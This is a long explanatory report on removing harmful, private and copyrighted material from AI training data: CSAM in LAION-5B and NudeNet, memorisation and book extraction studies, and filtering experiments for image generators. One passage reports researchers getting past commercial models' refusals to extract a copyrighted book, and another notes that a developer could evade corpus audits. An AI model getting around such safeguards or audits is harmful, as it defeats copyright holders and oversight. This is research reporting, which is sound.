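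LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It could not just delete the suspected links and publish the rest, because anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had initially hoped to clean the dataset, but decided for this reason that small corrections would not be enough.

#### How LAION cleaned the dataset

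In August 2024, LAION released a revised version of LAION-5B called Re-LAION-5B. It had obtained 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, and 3,114 from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of the LAION-5B images that it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so no one at LAION had to open a suspicious link (LAION, 2024).

The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The total was 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlap. The Canadian and British lists together account for at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, were on Thiel's list alone. A developer who used only the Canadian and British lists would have left those links in the dataset. One likely reason those lists missed them is that PhotoDNA had recognised altered copies of known images, which exact hashes miss.

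LAION removed about 65 million links in all, of which only one in 29,000 was a match, so that comparing the old and new versions would not reveal which links were illegal. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version. A stricter version, which also leaves out most lawful sexual content, has 176 million fewer links than the original. *MONET* dropped 1.29 million images because they were not in the English part of the stricter version.

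#### Why LAION calls its count an upper limit

LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the number of links that lead to potential CSAM. Its partners work to get known images taken offline, so many of the links are probably dead. LAION estimates that about 1,228 were, which is the difference between 2,236 and Stanford's 1,008.

The 1,008 validated images are a minimum for the whole dataset. The figure of 2,236 is a maximum only for working links to exact copies of images on the lists that LAION's partners held in July 2024. Exact matching can't find unknown images, or altered copies whose hashes are not on the lists. The figure also excludes dead links, but anyone who downloaded the images while those links worked may still have them. LAION wrote that its result "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of links, but the method can't support that conclusion.

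### NudeNet

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train programs that detect nudity. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse material or other abusive material involving minors, according to its press release, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of these images show victims whom the centre describes as identified or known.

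That is almost one image in 1,000, more than a thousand times the rate Stanford found in LAION-5B, although the centre used a broader definition. NudeNet's makers had collected many of its images from adult sites and social media, while LAION-5B drew on the wider web. The NudeNet figure may be too low because the centre, which combined image matching with manual review, did not search for previously unknown abuse images.

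The dataset had been on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It looked more closely at 50 of these projects and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers had spread abuse images while building tools meant to filter such content. After the centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from the site.

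### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's reports show how false matches can badly mislead the public. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports related to AI, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and politicians took these numbers as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for very different reasons.

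Amazon explained its reports in a January 2026 Bloomberg story, which The Star ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). None of the reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had scanned data it planned to use for training, much of it from the public web, and reported whatever matched a database of known abuse images. It had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. Exact matching has no such threshold, so Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes.

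In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC counts 1.1 million of these reports for 2025 and says they contained no actionable information. The reports did not include the image or its hash, and Amazon said it lacked the information about where the data came from.

Amazon later had people review the matches. According to its transparency report for 2025, Amazon had flagged 1,098,047 images and videos in training data, of which 4,376 were CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted its reports of them. It also gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images.

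The scan covered billions of items, so Amazon wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000. That is a lower error rate than in the invented example above, yet only one match in 251 was real. The low threshold was sensible for cleaning the training data, because Amazon removed all the flagged items before training and could easily spare them. Its mistake was sending the same unchecked list to an organisation that needs to find children and offenders.

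Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found and reported potential CSAM in their training data. Meta and Anthropic said that they scan theirs, and Anthropic added that it had not reported any CSAM from its training data. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in AI training data in 2025, excluding Amazon's. That figure is hard to reconcile with an NCMEC official's statement to Bloomberg two months earlier that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of reports.

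### What removal achieves

A developer who deletes an abuse image no longer possesses it and can't pass it on to anyone who downloads the dataset, whatever the effect on the model. Deletion also matters to the victims, many of whom know that pictures of their abuse are still circulating. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told 404 Media that keeping an image out of any place on the internet, including datasets, "is massive" for these children.

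Deleting a file or link from a dataset leaves the image on the web. To get it taken down, someone has to send its address to an organisation that can get the host to remove it, which is why the missing addresses in Amazon's reports mattered. LAION found it worrying that about 1,000 links to already known images still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

Old copies of the datasets also still exist. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford asked everyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with an intermediary to clean them. No central authority can check whether they did. NudeNet has the same problem, because people had been able to download it for six years.

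Cleaning a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, and Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on it. The Stanford study recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing the ones that lacked safety measures. At the end of December 2023, Thiel didn't know of any that had been taken down.

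## Does removing private data and copied works stop models reproducing them?

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to users. Removing someone's phone number or novel before training makes this much less likely, but the model can still reproduce a deleted passage if near-copies or overlapping fragments remain in the data. Auditors also struggle to find all the private data and copied works.

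### Looking for personal data

Auditors search text for personal data in two main ways. Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to pick out the names of people and places. For images, auditors also use software to read any text in the picture and detect faces.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, used all of these on DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images that followed LAION-5B. In April 2025 they tried to download a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, but about a fifth of the links no longer worked. Presidio, a Microsoft program, flagged 4,100 captions for government ID numbers, but many were random strings of digits or letters, so the team checked flagged items by hand and counted only what it could confirm. It found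 credit cards, passports, and a photograph of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

The search for résumés shows how much checking this takes. A keyword search found 3,634 images that the team could download, but only 805 (22%) were legible résumés that didn't look fake. The team then searched for each person online and confirmed 168 whose public profile or news coverage matched the résumé in at least three details, such as job title and university. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of identifiable people. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords missed some résumés and some people have no public profile.

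To protect privacy, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector over the images, and the download script blurs every face it found unless the user switches blurring off. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and got 1,445 detections in images where the first had found no face. They checked these images by hand and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face at all. The first detector had found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, so it missed only a few percent of the pictures with people in them. At that rate, though, 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset contain a face that it missed. Most of these faces are tiny, but some are sharp.

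### Tracing permission

Auditors look for works used without permission by tracing licences, which set out the owners' conditions for use. This is slow because people repackage datasets many times and often lose the licences in the process.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). Annotators collected every licence that hosting sites listed for a dataset, then looked for one that its creators had given to the data and not just to the accompanying code. If they found several, they applied the strictest. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69 to 72% of the datasets, and the annotators cut that share to about 30%.

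Some licence labels were also wrong. The original creators had restricted 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face listed 122 of these (28%) as open to commercial use. Uploaders had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

Even a correct licence may not cover everything in a dataset. CommonPool's licence allows commercial use, but it applies to the table of links and captions, not to the photographs. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and also checked the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from. Non-commercial licences covered 21% of the text, measured in tokens, but 99.8% of it had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. These restrictions don't necessarily make the text unlawful to use. Many are clauses in which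 OpenAI and other companies forbid customers to use model output to build competing models, and lawyers dispute whether such a clause binds someone who only downloads the resulting dataset.

Labelling has not improved much since. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that 74.7% of Hugging Face datasets have no recognisable licence tag. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers also dropped restrictive licence terms in 35.5% of cases when they built a model into an application. Auditors can't even start tracing the data behind most models, because developers declare the training datasets for only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026).

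Licence labels don't help an auditor find pirated works, but comparing the corpus with a known pirate collection can. The best-known collection is Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books shared over a file-sharing network. Several developers, including Meta, used it for training. An auditor who can't see the corpus can instead test whether the finished model can continue passages from those books.

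### Why models memorise repeated text

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to predict the next token. A passage that appears once normally changes them very little. If the same passage appears hundreds of times, each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction, until the model predicts each next token in the passage with high confidence.

In the standard test for memorisation, researchers take 100 tokens from the training corpus, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), and most prose is much less predictable. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the text.

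Repetition in training data drives memorisation, so deduplication should reduce it. According to *Merlin* (2026), a later paper on deduplication, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same group's models, which were trained on C4. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, the model trained on data with exact duplicates removed had memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained without deduplication. For sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, deduplication made no difference. The paper suggests this was because the deduplication program had missed near-copies.

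Later work supports that explanation. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of each artificial passage in a training corpus, then tested how well they could tell from the model which passages they had planted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 when the ten versions were identical and 0.87 when they had replaced four tokens in each version. Small changes like these got past a deduplication program that looks for repeated runs of 50 tokens.

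Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything in the corpus, and *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that models memorise some text even with little or no repetition. Someone who wants a passage removed has to get every copy deleted. That can be difficult for private individuals too. Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues confirmed, 20 had copies on several image-hosting sites.

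### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3 in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The table shows the share of each of two novels that lies in passages where this probability was at least 1%. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

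| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B could write out almost the whole of *Harry Potter* from its first few words, although it had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. A low average for a whole corpus therefore doesn't rule out near-complete memorisation of a famous book. Popular books are probably easier to memorise because so many websites quote them. Deleting Books3 from a corpus would not remove the passages of *Harry Potter* quoted on those websites.

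Both of the study's control tests suggest that leaving books out of training data does stop models reproducing them. Phi 4, a model trained without whole copyrighted books, reproduced only four short passages from the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. The Llama models reproduced nothing distinctive from four books published after they were trained. Phi 4 differs from Llama in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of leaving books out.

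Companies can also train a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, but the text stays in the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% when the researchers simply asked them to continue it. The other two refused at first, but the researchers got past the safeguards and obtained nearly the whole book from one and part of the first chapter from the other. *Harry Potter* was again an extreme case, as most attempts across eleven copyrighted books produced 10% of the text or less.

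All figures for how much text a model can reproduce depend on what counts as a copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counted continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens, as well as exact copies. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages that one model could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

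A looser rule for counting matches can inflate the result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper that plaintiffs in copyright cases want to cite, reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counted any match of five words. The researchers had also prompted the models with detailed summaries of each excerpt, which can reveal the wording, and had collected about 100 times as much text as each book contains. They ran no control test on books that the models had never seen. Cooper co-wrote the other book measurements described here, so is not neutral, but the objection is sound because a phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily occur by chance. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real.

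### Text that models complete after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed texts from the training data and trained the same model again, which none of these book studies did. Their results, reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, are the main evidence against relying on removal.

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave a model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this in 151,598 cases. The researchers deleted the recorded passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

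When the team deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new model could still complete about 40% of the list. That share fell to about 1% when the team deleted every 50-token stretch that had at least five consecutive tokens in common with anything on the list.

Most of the 40% seems to come from near-copies. One family-history website, for example, uses the same template for many surnames, so deleting the opening of its page on the Irish McSweeneys leaves almost identical pages about other families. The researchers checked a random sample of the deleted texts that the model still reproduced and found near-copies of every one. The remaining 1% consists largely of simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that sequence. The researchers found no case in which a model reproduced a deleted text without near-copies or an obvious pattern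 to go on.

The experiment therefore shows that text often remains in a corpus after someone has "removed" it, not that a model can reinvent a novel it has never seen. The 40% figure may not apply to today's largest models or to whole books, because the models tested were small by current standards and completing 25 tokens is easier than completing the usual 50.

Deleting exact copies removed 0.05% of the corpus, deleting stretches with a ten-token overlap removed 1.6%, and deleting everything with a five-token overlap removed 31%. A list of 151,598 passages contains up to seven million different five-token phrases, many of which are probably ordinary English. Applying the five-token rule to a single novel would remove less of the corpus, but it would still delete many unrelated pages that happen to share a common phrase with the novel.

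In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to reproduce a text from fragments alone. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, that were too recent for the models to have seen. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text and fine-tuned models on them. Even when about half of the tokens were replaced at random, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original word for word. Each version had lost different tokens, so together they still contained the whole text. Short fragments of 25 tokens, padded with random tokens, mostly failed. Larger models generally did better.

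The researchers damaged these copies on purpose, but the web already contains similar ones, such as excerpts, scans with misread letters and transcripts with spelling mistakes. A dishonest developer could also use the method to train on a text and still pass an audit that searches the corpus for matching passages.

A developer who says that a work "has been removed" should state what counted as a copy, because the claim could mean deleting one file, every exact copy, or every passage above a certain degree of overlap. The best check is to search the corpus for near-copies and then test the trained model on the removed text, using comparable text from outside the training data as a control. For personal data, Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some details can lead a model to memorise others that remain.

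### Corpora built only from permitted sources

A developer can build a dataset only from works it has permission to use, instead of removing works from a web crawl. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* accepts only text that is in the public domain or has a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use and adaptation with no condition except naming the source.

This rule excludes even Wikipedia, whose licence requires anyone who adapts its text to share the result on the same terms. The team assumes a court might treat a model as an adaptation of its training data. As a substitute for Wikipedia, the team took facts from Wikidata, a free database, and wrote scripts that turned them into Dutch sentences. A language model then rephrased the sentences to make them less repetitive. The team left out people who have no Wikipedia page, to protect their privacy.

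The team also searched seven Common Crawl archives for pages with a suitable licence. Searching only for the words "Creative Commons" would wrongly include some pages, because the licence on a page may cover only its icons. The team's program therefore records where the licence appears. The team kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, and dropped any website that also had pages under other licences.

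The finished corpus has about 523 billion tokens, including 36 billion tokens of newly collected Dutch text. The Olmo team used about eleven times as many tokens as the full corpus for pretraining. Permitted text is also unusually old. For example, all the works that Dutch archives contributed are at least 100 years old.

It is uncertain how much performance a model loses when trained only on permitted text. Measuring this would require training two otherwise identical models, one on permitted text and one on ordinary web text. The GPT-NL team accepts that broad web crawls help a model answer questions about topics on the web, so its model will probably know less. It considers this acceptable because it designed the model mainly to explain documents that users supply. The loss may be greater in post-training. In the Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit, datasets open to commercial use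 covered an average of 1.7 kinds of task, compared with 3.4 for restricted ones. Creative writing and logic were among the tasks with the most restrictions.

Getting permission to use a work also does not stop a model from memorising it. The model can still repeat a licensed article word for word, and a photographer who licenses a portrait may not have asked the person in it.

### Inference and imitation

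Removal works best against leaks of private records and long copied passages, and does much less to limit what a model can infer. CommonPool's makers found that models trained on the version with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender clearly better than chance. Faces that the detector missed may have helped, as may clothing, surroundings and captions. Deleting a person's records also would not prevent a model from guessing their religion or health from patterns it learned from other people's data.

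The tests described above count copied words, so a model that writes a new story in a living author's style would pass all of them. Deleting every book by that author would probably make the imitation less accurate, but the model could still learn from reviews, excerpts and fan fiction.

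## Does removing unsafe images make image generators safer?

Removing unsafe images from the training data makes an image generator somewhat less likely to produce such images when users ask for them. In the most thorough experiment so far, removal prevented about a fifth of them. Removal does much less to stop a determined user, partly because a generator can combine harmless things from its training images into a new, harmful one.

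### One generator, seven datasets

Comparing published generators can't establish whether removing unsafe images makes them safer, because they differ in many other ways. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year. Developers may have filtered their training images less, but newer generators also make more realistic pictures, which alone could raise the measured rate.

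The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on seven datasets and changed nothing else. They started with a pool of 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard, an image classifier, marked 96,000 of these as unsafe in nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. This broad label covers many pictures that are lawful and that some people would consider harmless.

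The team lowered the contamination rate by removing the marked images, and raised it by duplicating marked images or putting all 96,000 into a smaller dataset. Each finished model then made 10,000 images from the same list of prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were designed to produce unsafe images, with 1,000 for each heading.

| Images in the dataset | Unsafe images | Contamination rate | Unsafe outputs |
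|---|---|---|---|
| About 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (the original pool) | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000, with duplicates | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with duplicates | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

More unsafe images in training led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. The first 1.2% of contamination added four percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarised the results with a curve, in which p is the contamination rate and q the share of unsafe outputs, both in percent:

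q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 0 the second term disappears. As p grows, the fraction approaches 1, so q approaches a ceiling of about 27%. At p = 1.2, the level in the original pool, the fraction is exactly one half, so that pool already had half of the largest possible effect. Cutting contamination from 10% to 5% would therefore help very little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last percent or two. The team fitted the curve's four adjustable numbers to seven results, so the curve describes this experiment and may not hold elsewhere.

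The individual percentages are rough. When the team repeated the training and image generation with different random starting points, the rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the filtered model and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the unfiltered one. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, so the gap of about four points remained. The published grid of these repeats probably contains a mistake, because for each model the first row and first column list the same five figures, although they should come from different runs. However, in a later repeat with a second starting point, the results for three of the datasets were within 0.4 points of the first run.

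The percentages also depend on the classifier. When the original classifier and three others were applied to the same outputs, the rate for the filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But all four rated the filtered model safest, and the model with 5% contamination less safe than the one trained on the original pool. The comparison between datasets is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

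### Share or count?

A large dataset contains more unsafe images than a small one with the same contamination rate. To find out whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters, the team compared datasets that differed in only one of the two.

- **Same count, different share.** The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they were spread among 7.94 million images, and 26.2% when they were among one million.
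- **Same share, different count.** At a contamination rate of 1.2%, the model trained on 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs and the model trained on 12,100 produced 21.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The dataset of 100,000 images doesn't fit this pattern. Only 1.2% of its images were unsafe, the lowest share of the three, but the model trained on it generated unsafe images at the highest rate. The researchers suspect that the dataset was too small and uniform to train a good model.

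A weakness of these comparisons is that the share of unsafe images and the number of times a model processed one rose together. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, so it processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats. Models with smaller datasets processed each image more often. Whatever the size of the dataset, about 2.5 million of the images processed were unsafe at 9.6% contamination, compared with about 310,000 at 1.2%.

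The team later trained another model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long, to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of the total number shown during training. Doubling the total barely changed the rate of unsafe outputs (18.4% before, 18.8% after). Doubling the share to 1.2% with the usual amount of training raised the rate by 1.6 points. This supports the view that the share matters, although the evidence comes from a single run and each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

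A filter that catches half of the unsafe images may provide less than half of the benefit. In the same run, on the subset of prompts used for this comparison, the rate was 20.0% with none of the unsafe images removed, 18.4% with half removed, and 15.6% with all removed.

The share of unsafe images may matter less for very specific subjects. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that a generator needs 200 to 600 pictures to imitate a particular person's face or an art style. Five hundred pictures of one person make up only 0.00005% of a corpus of a billion images, so an auditor could report a very low contamination rate and still have missed enough pictures for the model to imitate that person's face.

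### Who benefits from the filtering?

Friedrich and colleagues' claim of a "17-fold amplification", from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs, is misleading because nine in ten prompts asked for something unsafe. On the ordinary prompts, 0.9% of the same model's images were unsafe, a smaller share than in its training data. With a different mix of prompts, the researchers could have obtained almost any ratio between the unsafe shares of outputs and training images.

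The fully filtered model did no better on the ordinary prompts, producing 12 flagged images from 1,000 compared with five from the model with 9.6% contamination. These few flags are probably classifier errors. A thousand prompts are also too few to detect a small effect, such as a rise in flagged images from 1% to 1.3%, though a rise of that size would matter to a company whose generator makes millions of images a day.

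On prompts that sought unsafe images, filtering the original pool reduced the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth. The paper emphasises a larger reduction of about ten percentage points, or 35%, but this starts from a dataset in which the team had raised contamination to 5%. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer whose corpus resembles the original pool.

The benefit was concentrated in a few kinds of picture. The original pool raised unsafe outputs by four points. Nudity accounted for 1.8 of those points but only 28% of the unsafe training images, while weapons and drugs accounted for 0.8 points and 37.5% of the images. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the contamination rate. A model has to see nudity to draw it well, but it can produce a hateful picture by combining ordinary people, objects and symbols. A developer with a limited budget would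 do better to filter nudity and sexual content thoroughly than to remove as many flagged images as possible.

Filtering made almost no difference to image quality. On a standard score that compares generated pictures with real photographs (lower is better), the filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. Scores for how well pictures matched their prompts were also practically the same. This is not surprising, since the filter removed only about one image in eighty.

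A bigger reason for caution is that the main training pool came entirely from other image generators, mostly Flux, which is made by Black Forest Labs, where the lead author works. Commercial generators have safeguards, so this pool may contain little of the worst material on the web. The team also trained one model on 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard had marked safe, and 23.1% of the images it produced were unsafe, a higher share than for the model trained on the unfiltered synthetic pool. But the team didn't train a matching model on unfiltered web images, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps with real photographs.

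The researchers also could not lawfully train on CSAM or test for it, so their results are not direct evidence of whether filtering stops a generator from producing illegal images.

### Unsafe images from a filtered corpus

Even after full filtering of the training data, 16.6% of the model's images were unsafe. This may be partly because LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images in the pool. To test this, the team trained a model using only images that all four classifiers labelled safe. This much stricter filter lowered the rate only to 13.6%, so missed images can explain only a small part of the remaining unsafe output.

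Another possible source of unsafe output was the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Developers usually use an encoder that someone else has trained on web data, so it may link words to unsafe content even if the generator's own training images are clean. The team trained the generator with three different encoders, including SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts.

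| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, original pool | Unsafe outputs, filtered pool |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (used in the main experiment) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering the images reduced the rate of unsafe outputs with every encoder, but replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP had a larger effect. With CLIP, filtering cut the rate by 3.8 percentage points, while switching to SafeCLIP on the unfiltered images cut it by 5.5 points. Combining SafeCLIP with filtering gave the lowest rate.

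In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the encoder for the unsafe images that remained after filtering. They later withdrew this explanation. Removing the feature of the encoder's output that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones had not lowered the rate of unsafe images (15.6% before, 16.8% after). They now think the generator's main network composes unsafe images from safe parts. This is plausible, but they reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations.

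Results were similar for a generator with three times as many parameters. Its rate was 16.3% when trained on the filtered pool and 19.7% when trained on the original one.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a generator before release, often on a small set of attractive pictures. The team did this with all seven models, using about 3,100 images that all four classifiers labelled as safe.

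Unsafe outputs rose in every case after fine-tuning. The rate went from 16.6% to 25.3% for the fully filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original, unfiltered pool. The filtered model's advantage shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3, and its rate after fine-tuning was higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on safe pictures made the model's output more realistic in general, so its unsafe pictures became easier to recognise. The safe pictures probably did not teach the model anything unsafe. The classifier may also have flagged damaged images as unsafe. The original fine-tuning went through the small dataset about 1,600 times, and when the team repeated it on different hardware with the SafeCLIP model, the pictures broke down into artefacts that the classifier flagged. But a run one-twentieth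 as long still raised the filtered model's rate of flagged pictures by 8.7 points, so the effect does not depend on such extreme training.

Developers therefore have to test a model again after each round of training, even if the new data are harmless.

### Combining lawful concepts

A generator trained on pictures of astronauts and of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if no training picture showed one. Researchers call this composition, and it is a large part of what makes generators useful. It also lets a model combine two lawful concepts into an unlawful image. In child safety principles signed in 2024, AI companies acknowledge that a model trained on adult sexual content and on ordinary pictures of children may produce abuse images (Thorn (2024), a progress report). Removing known abuse images by their hashes is necessary for other reasons, but it does not prevent a model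 from combining lawful material in this way.

For that reason, Thorn, a child safety non-profit, warns that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough". It recommends keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual material in training data. Thorn sells tools for detecting abuse material, so it has a commercial interest in some of its advice, though not obviously in this part. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, commits to the same separation in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*.

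A developer who doesn't want to train a model on both sexual images and images of children has to remove all images of at least one kind. Removing all images of people would be safer still, but few customers would want a generator that can't draw people.

In 2022, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not contain both children and NSFW content, meaning sexual and other content unsuitable for work. The company therefore had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", he said (quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*). It removed the sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and some users accused it of censorship (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*).

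For the first filter, LAION's detector scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the developers set the limit at 0.1, which Microsoft describes as conservative on its page for the model. Such a low limit also removes many harmless pictures. Weeks later, in December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1 with "less restrictive dataset filtering" (Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022)). The new limit was 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, so the filter removed only images that the detector scored as almost certainly unsafe. The company made version 2.1 by training the 2.0 model further on the less filtered data.

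*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion using 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. On average, 20.9% of the images from version 1.5 were unsafe, compared with 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from the later Stable Diffusion XL. Version 2.1 still made some sexual images. The fall from 1.5 to 2.1 is consistent with filtering helping, but version 2 also had a new text encoder, which can make a large difference by itself. Stability AI has not disclosed how it filtered the data for XL.

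This decline may differ from the rise that Friedrich and colleagues found across 17 generators because most of Wu and colleagues' prompts concerned sexual content, which developers often filter. In Friedrich and colleagues' study, the rise was steepest for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed flat.

The older version also stayed in use after the release of a safer one. Partnership on AI (2024) reported that offenders still most often used models built on version 1.5, which had been trained on both sexual images and pictures of children.

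### Removing every image of a child

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other option, removing images of children from the training data. They chose it partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

They first checked whether software can find all the images of children in a dataset, comparing more than 20 methods on hand-labelled pictures. The best method found 93.9% of the images of children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures of people. About two in three of the images it flagged showed no child.

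In one dataset the researchers used, about 7% of the images showed a child. If the same share of LAION-2B-en's 2.3 billion images did, the best method, which misses 6% of such images, would leave about ten million of them in the dataset. Labelling all of LAION-2B-en one image at a time would take at least ten years, although a company with many processors could do it much faster.

The researchers then trained generators from scratch on two public datasets, one with 2.3 million images and one with 34 million, with and without filtering. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset, leaving at least 9,800 images of children in the smaller one and about 519,000 in the larger one.

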